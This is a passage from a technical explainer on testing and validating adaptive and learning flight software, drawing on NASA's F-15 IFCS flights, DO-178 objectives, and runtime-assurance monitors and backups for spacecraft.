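| 5 | Works in real time with highly realistic inputs | An operator, in simulation |
| 6 | Meets all qualification criteria on relevant computing hardware, with normal and abnormal inputs | An operator, in a relevant environment |
| 7 | Tested in specific scenarios on a prototype, in the final environment or a close imitation | An operator, in the operational environment |
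| 8 | Has passed all formal tests for the expected conditions, including stress tests | An operator, in many conditions, including some known to cause errors |
| 9 | Has worked in successful missions for multiple programmes | The whole community of operators, in many conditions |

The scales for software maturity and user trust can give different results. High trust in immature software leads to overconfidence, and users may leave a useful, mature system switched off if they have little trust in it. A team has to ask users how much they trust the system because it cannot determine this from telemetry alone.

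Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the levels with a learned controller for docking. At level 7, a real satellite in orbit performs the manoeuvre with a target that exists only in a simulation on the ground, so there is no risk of collision. At level 8, two real satellites make the approach in steps. Before each step, the controller calculates what it would do, and operators must give permission for it to proceed. After docking, the operators separate the satellites and repeat the test from other angles and in different light.

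The Aerospace, InnoCube and Astrobee flights come closest to level 7 for evidence of performance, because each tested specific scenarios in space. Level 8 requires tests across the expected conditions, so repeating the same scenario would not raise any of them to that level. A team can also reach orbit without meeting every requirement of level 6, such as tests with abnormal inputs.

The scale leaves much to judgement because it does not specify how many scenarios make up "multiple task conditions" or what coverage a team needs at level 8. Levels 3 and 7 also have the same description of software maturity, "early prototypes", although level 6 already requires code that meets flight standards. This is probably a copying error, but it could lead two assessors to give the same project different grades. Hobbs and colleagues present the levels as a starting point and ask for reports from people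 who try them.

AEGIS, software that chooses rocks for Mars rovers to study, has the kind of record that level 9 requires. NASA first uploaded it to the Opportunity rover in December 2009, when the rover had been on Mars for almost six years, its main mission was over and the team could accept more risk. Operators let AEGIS carry out progressively more steps of an observation before they allowed it to complete one. The Curiosity rover has used it routinely since May 2016, and NASA later included it in the main mission of the Perseverance rover.

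## Components that change after launch

None of the tests before Opportunity's launch covered AEGIS, because NASA uploaded it years later. Smaller updates cause the same problem. A coverage figure applies to the software version and conditions that were tested. When either changes, engineers have to work out which earlier results are still valid.

Their options depend on how the change happens:

- Engineers can train a new version on the ground and upload it. They can test it before it takes control.
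- A controller can tune its own parameters in flight, within limits that engineers fixed before launch. They can test the limits and a sample of the values in between.
- A network can keep learning on board. The version in control may then be one that nobody has tested.

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* predicts a gradual move from networks that stay fixed after launch to networks updated by regular uploads, and perhaps later to networks that learn on board.

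### Choosing which tests to repeat after an upload

With a rule-based model, engineers can often trace a change to particular tests. Suppose a new radio mode on the earlier example's spacecraft, which has 200 watts of power, raises the power for transmitting from 120 to 145 watts. Transmitting while heating a thruster now takes 205 watts instead of 180, so the planner has to schedule the two separately. The engineers should repeat every test whose plan includes a transmission and check planning times, because a tighter constraint can force the planner to backtrack, as it did when the Remote Agent's mission plan lost its slack.

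Retraining a network can change every weight, and engineers cannot tell from the weights which outputs will change. In *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study published by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) explain that inspection often cannot link a network's structure to its requirements. Engineers can establish the link only by showing that the network behaves as specified, so the safe default is to repeat every test after retraining.

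| What changed | Earlier results that still apply | Tests to repeat or add |
|---|---|---|
| A constraint in a domain model | Correctness of plans that do not use the constraint | Plans that use it, goals that now conflict, and planning times |
| A network's weights or training data | None, although the test images and labels remain usable | All tests on recorded data, then closed-loop and hardware tests |
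| The operating conditions, with the same software | Results for the old conditions | Each new condition in combination with the old ones |

The change in the last row can lower coverage even if the software stays the same. If the ACTIONS wildfire detector also had to work at night, its table would grow from 1,800 combinations to 2,400. Tests that had covered every combination would then cover 75%.

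After retraining a network, engineers should compare the old and new versions image by image as well as on average. Suppose the old version is right on 950 of 1,000 test images and the new one on 960. The new version may have corrected 40 mistakes and made 30 new ones. If all 30 are pictures of small fires under cloud, the upload could do more harm than good. Engineers also need fresh test images from time to time, since ECSS advises using a test set only once.

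Mathematical analysis can strengthen the tests of a small network. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a network that estimates the fuel in an aircraft's tanks from sensor readings. Its developers proved limits on how its output could vary between test points. Suppose tests at every centimetre of fuel depth show errors below 5 litres, and analysis shows that the error can change by at most 2 litres per centimetre. No depth in the tested range is more than half a centimetre from a test, so the error is below 6 litres throughout that range. Such limits are much harder to prove when the input is an image with thousands of pixels.

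*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) compares approval to a driving licence, which covers certain vehicles and uses. A drone might first receive a licence for light winds over flat ground, and later one for stronger winds. After an update, engineers test the drone again and may have to narrow its licence. Tate and colleagues considered the design of quick, affordable retests an open research problem.

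### How a controller tunes itself

A spacecraft gets lighter as it burns propellant, so the same thrust accelerates it more. A conventional controller can look up the settings for each propellant level in a table. Wilkinson and colleagues do not count this as adaptation, and standard methods can verify it because the settings are known in advance. An adaptive controller instead compares the vehicle's response with the desired response and adjusts its own settings to reduce the difference.

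The rule for these adjustments is called the adaptation law. For a single weight in the network on NASA's F-15, it was roughly

change per second = −gain × (error × input + damping × |error| × weight)

The error is calculated from the difference between the desired and actual response. The input is a measurement or command, such as the aircraft's angle to the airflow. The controller multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results to its normal command. The gain sets the learning speed, and the damping pulls the weight back towards zero.

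Suppose the error is 2, the input is 1, the gain is 0.1 and the damping is 0.5. A weight that starts at zero initially changes by −0.2 per second. If the error stayed at 2, the weight would level off at −2, where the two terms in brackets cancel. The damping therefore limits the weight even if learning fails to remove the error.

In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues cite a Lyapunov proof that the controller's weights and its error in following the desired response stay bounded. Such a proof uses a quantity that resembles energy and grows with the errors. If this quantity always shrinks when the errors are large, the errors cannot grow without limit. But the bound may be too loose for the mission, for example if the proof only limits pointing error to 20° and a camera needs 1°.

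The proof also depends on assumptions, including two given by Wilkinson and colleagues, that the vehicle responds in proportion to commands and that the controller works continuously. A thruster at full power breaks the first assumption. Every digital computer breaks the second because it calculates in steps; the F-15's network, for example, updated its weights 80 times a second. Adaptation cannot help if no working actuator can produce the required motion.

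Engineers therefore have to test or monitor each assumption. They also have to choose the gain carefully, because it sets how fast the controller learns. A high gain can cause violent responses during learning, and a low gain may correct the problem too late. L1 adaptive control is designed to allow fast learning without losing stability.

### NASA's F-15 flights

In early 2006, two pilots tested the network on the NF-15B with one stabilator frozen. The stabilators are the movable tail surfaces that provide most of the aircraft's pitch and roll control. The network ran on a single processor, without a duplicate to catch its errors, so NASA limited what it could learn and command.

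The weights had maximum values, and the network had a dead zone, a range of small errors that it ignored. Engineers set the threshold for learning at 120% of the errors they measured in simulations of moderately aggressive manoeuvres without a failure.

The first safety monitor switched the network off when a measurement, such as acceleration, passed a fixed limit. Larson and colleagues tested it in simulation with a fault that drove the controls hard in one direction. The monitor switched the network off at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a similar test in roll, the monitor never switched the network off.

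The team added a "floating limiter", which checked the network's commands before the aircraft had time to respond. It let each command change quickly within a window that itself moved slowly. If the command stayed at one edge of the window, the limiter slowed it and stopped the learning. After 0.1 to 0.25 seconds of this, depending on the axis, the limiter switched the network off. With the limiter, acceleration peaked at about 2.3 g in the same simulated fault.

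To test the limiter, engineers simulated each manoeuvre repeatedly, inserting the fault half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. In a few cases the limiter was too sensitive and switched off a healthy network almost immediately. The team corrected some faults by replacing settings files without changing the program, and then repeated only selected tests. These files contained the dead zones, and the flights showed that such settings could matter a great deal.

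The pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, give these ratings for precise tracking:

| Stabilator position, relative to normal | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on |
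|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −2° | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −4° | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in both |

The network generally improved the pitch response, but the ratings did not improve consistently. In the two cases rated 7, the aircraft tended to rock from side to side as the pilot tried to correct it. Pilot A's rating improved from 5 to 3 without the network, which shows that the pilots were learning, so a better rating was not necessarily due to the network.

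Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the rocking to two weights. The first, which fed roll commands into the pitch controls, had become unusually large. The second, in the roll controls, could have offset it but hardly changed because the roll errors fell inside the dead zone. In a model of the aircraft, moving the second weight from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5 restored the desired response.

The three stabilator positions gave the aircraft nearly the same dynamics, yet the network finished with different weights. Specifying only the failure in a test therefore does not determine which weights the controller will use. The network had 23 weights, and even three values for each would give 94 billion combinations. However, the rocking depended mainly on two weights, so testing every pair of weight values in the model might have revealed it before the flights.

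Later flights made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards, the small surfaces ahead of the wing, responded to the airflow. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports how much the control response could weaken before the aircraft became unstable. Without the network, this margin was 46% at the mildest setting reported and 7% at the most severe. The network improved the margins, but its weights kept changing as the pilots manoeuvred, so a margin measured at one moment might not hold later. The network also learned only to reduce errors and had no way to maximise the margin.

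Bosworth's *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System* reports that the safety monitors switched the network off only after very aggressive pilot inputs. The flights therefore did not show whether the floating limiter would stop a faulty network in the air.

### Adaptive software and the DO-178 objectives

DO-178 is the main guidance for assuring aircraft software. Wilkinson and colleagues took its objectives one by one and asked whether an adaptive flight controller could meet them. Their example learned continuously but used its new settings only after a trigger, such as a pilot's command or a detected failure. These were some of the results:

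| Objective | Difficulty for the adaptive controller |
|---|---|
| Software requirements capture the system's requirements | Stability may be lost as engineers divide a system requirement into smaller ones |
| Test procedures have correct expected results | The right output depends on what the controller has learned |
| The software fits the computer's time and memory | The worst case may depend on what it has learned |
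| Tests cover normal and abnormal conditions | Each condition can occur with many learned settings |
| Tests cover the program's structure | Full code coverage does not measure coverage of the learned settings |
| The code follows the coding standard | Possibly none |

Structural coverage, including MC/DC, is an inadequate measure of testing for adaptive components because a short test can execute every line of an adaptation law while the weights stay close to their starting values.

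Wilkinson and colleagues called for two techniques that did not exist in 2016. One would divide the possible learned settings into a manageable number of classes, and the other would measure how many of those classes the verification had covered. Because neither technique was available, they recommended relying more on proofs and simulation than on tests. They also wanted limits on every learned value and a fallback for when the controller exceeds them.

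The study's example behaves predictably if engineers know its complete starting state, including the learned values. A team can therefore repeat a flight in a simulator if the vehicle records those values. The study covers only one type of controller, has an incomplete table of objectives, and does not represent FAA policy.

### Runtime assurance for a network that learns on board

Training on board leaves less time to test a new version before it takes control, so *A Practical Framework* predicts that missions that train on board will rely heavily on watchdogs and on runtime assurance, such as ECSS's safety cage.

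Suppose a spacecraft is 12.5 metres from a dead satellite, approaches at 0.2 metres per second and must stay at least 10 metres away. Its thrusters can slow it by 0.01 metres per second every second, so it needs 2 metres to stop. Runtime assurance could work like this:

1. The network proposes to continue at the same speed for five seconds.
2. The monitor predicts the result. The spacecraft would be 11.5 metres away and, after full braking, would stop at 9.5 metres.
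3. The monitor compares this with the 10-metre limit and finds that the command is unsafe.
4. A switching system gives control to a backup, which brakes fully and stops at 10.5 metres. A filtering system changes the command as little as possible. Here, it would brake at just under half strength for the five seconds, which still leaves room to stop at 10 metres.

A monitor that waited until the spacecraft reached 10 metres would act too late, as the F-15's first monitor did, and the spacecraft would stop at 8 metres.

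Switching to a backup is simpler, but each backup usually protects against only one or a few dangers. A filter can enforce several limits at once and interferes less with the network, but it needs access to low-level commands. If it can change only the next position or direction that the network requests, it cannot directly limit speed or torque.

A watchdog checks whether the network is still performing well in conditions like those in which engineers validated it. It may use the distance from the training data or, like BetterNet, the activity of the network's neurons.

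If a network changes by learning on board, the neuron activity that a watchdog like BetterNet monitors may no longer predict the same performance. The team would have to refit and retest the watchdog, or use one that does not depend on the network's neurons.

### Validating the monitor, the backup and the switch

The monitor in the example depends on an accurate distance. If the spacecraft is a metre closer than it estimates, full braking stops it at 9.5 metres instead of 10.5. Engineers therefore need to test the monitor with sensor errors and delays, and preferably give it a measurement that the network does not use. They also need to count missed dangers and unnecessary interventions.

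A monitor can also hide a fault. Tate and colleagues describe how developers of the Boeing 787 built a check for misaligned packets of transponder data into the software that handled the packets. Nobody set a standard for the new feature or monitored it in testing, so the developers did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long recovery took.

The backup must work in the conditions that cause the switch. If a weakened thruster provides only half its normal braking, the spacecraft stops at 8.5 metres even though the monitor made the right decision. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that when an adaptive controller is meant to cope with severe damage, there may be no fixed controller that could take over safely.

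The switch needs its own tests because a sudden change of controller can jolt the vehicle. For the F-15, the pilot required that switching off the network change acceleration by no more than 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways. Engineers can reduce the jolt by blending the old and new commands over a short period, but they must check that the blend does not delay an urgent response. They should also test what happens if the monitor keeps switching between the two controllers.

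### The case for continuous validation

Missions to distant worlds give engineers a reason to accept these difficulties. Ono and colleagues note that NASA explored Mars through 22 missions, each building on earlier ones, but a flight to Saturn's moons takes about ten years. They propose spacecraft that can change their functions through software after arrival, in response to the conditions they encounter.

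The mission's goals could change too. Cassini discovered a plume rising from Saturn's moon Enceladus and later flew through it, although engineers had not designed its instruments to look for signs of life. When goals change, even unchanged software needs new validation because it must meet different requirements.

Engineers would have to keep validating throughout the flight. Tate and colleagues suggest testing at regular intervals and after certain events, such as a growing difference between the software's decisions and the desired behaviour. If the learned version performs worse, the team may be able to restore the original.

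Engineers could test each learned version of a small network on the ground. *A Practical Framework* describes typical control networks as having two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 neurons. A network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and three outputs has about 5,000 adjustable values, or about 20 kilobytes. The spacecraft could send these values to Earth, where engineers would run the whole test set on an exact copy of the network.

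The network must not change while people are testing it, or the results will describe an old version. The spacecraft could keep flying with the last approved version while a second copy learns in the background. This turns onboard learning into a series of updates that people can test, but it slows adaptation. A spacecraft far from Earth that has to adapt within minutes cannot wait for these tests.

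Runtime assurance could let such a spacecraft use the new version immediately, but staying within safety limits does not ensure mission success. The CubeSat kept its sensor away from the Sun but failed to point it where the mission required. Similarly, a spacecraft that avoided collisions in 100 simulated approaches would complete only 70 of them if its backup stopped it short of the target in the other 30. During a single flyby of Neptune, one unnecessary switch to a safe mode could protect the spacecraft but lose the observations it was sent to make.
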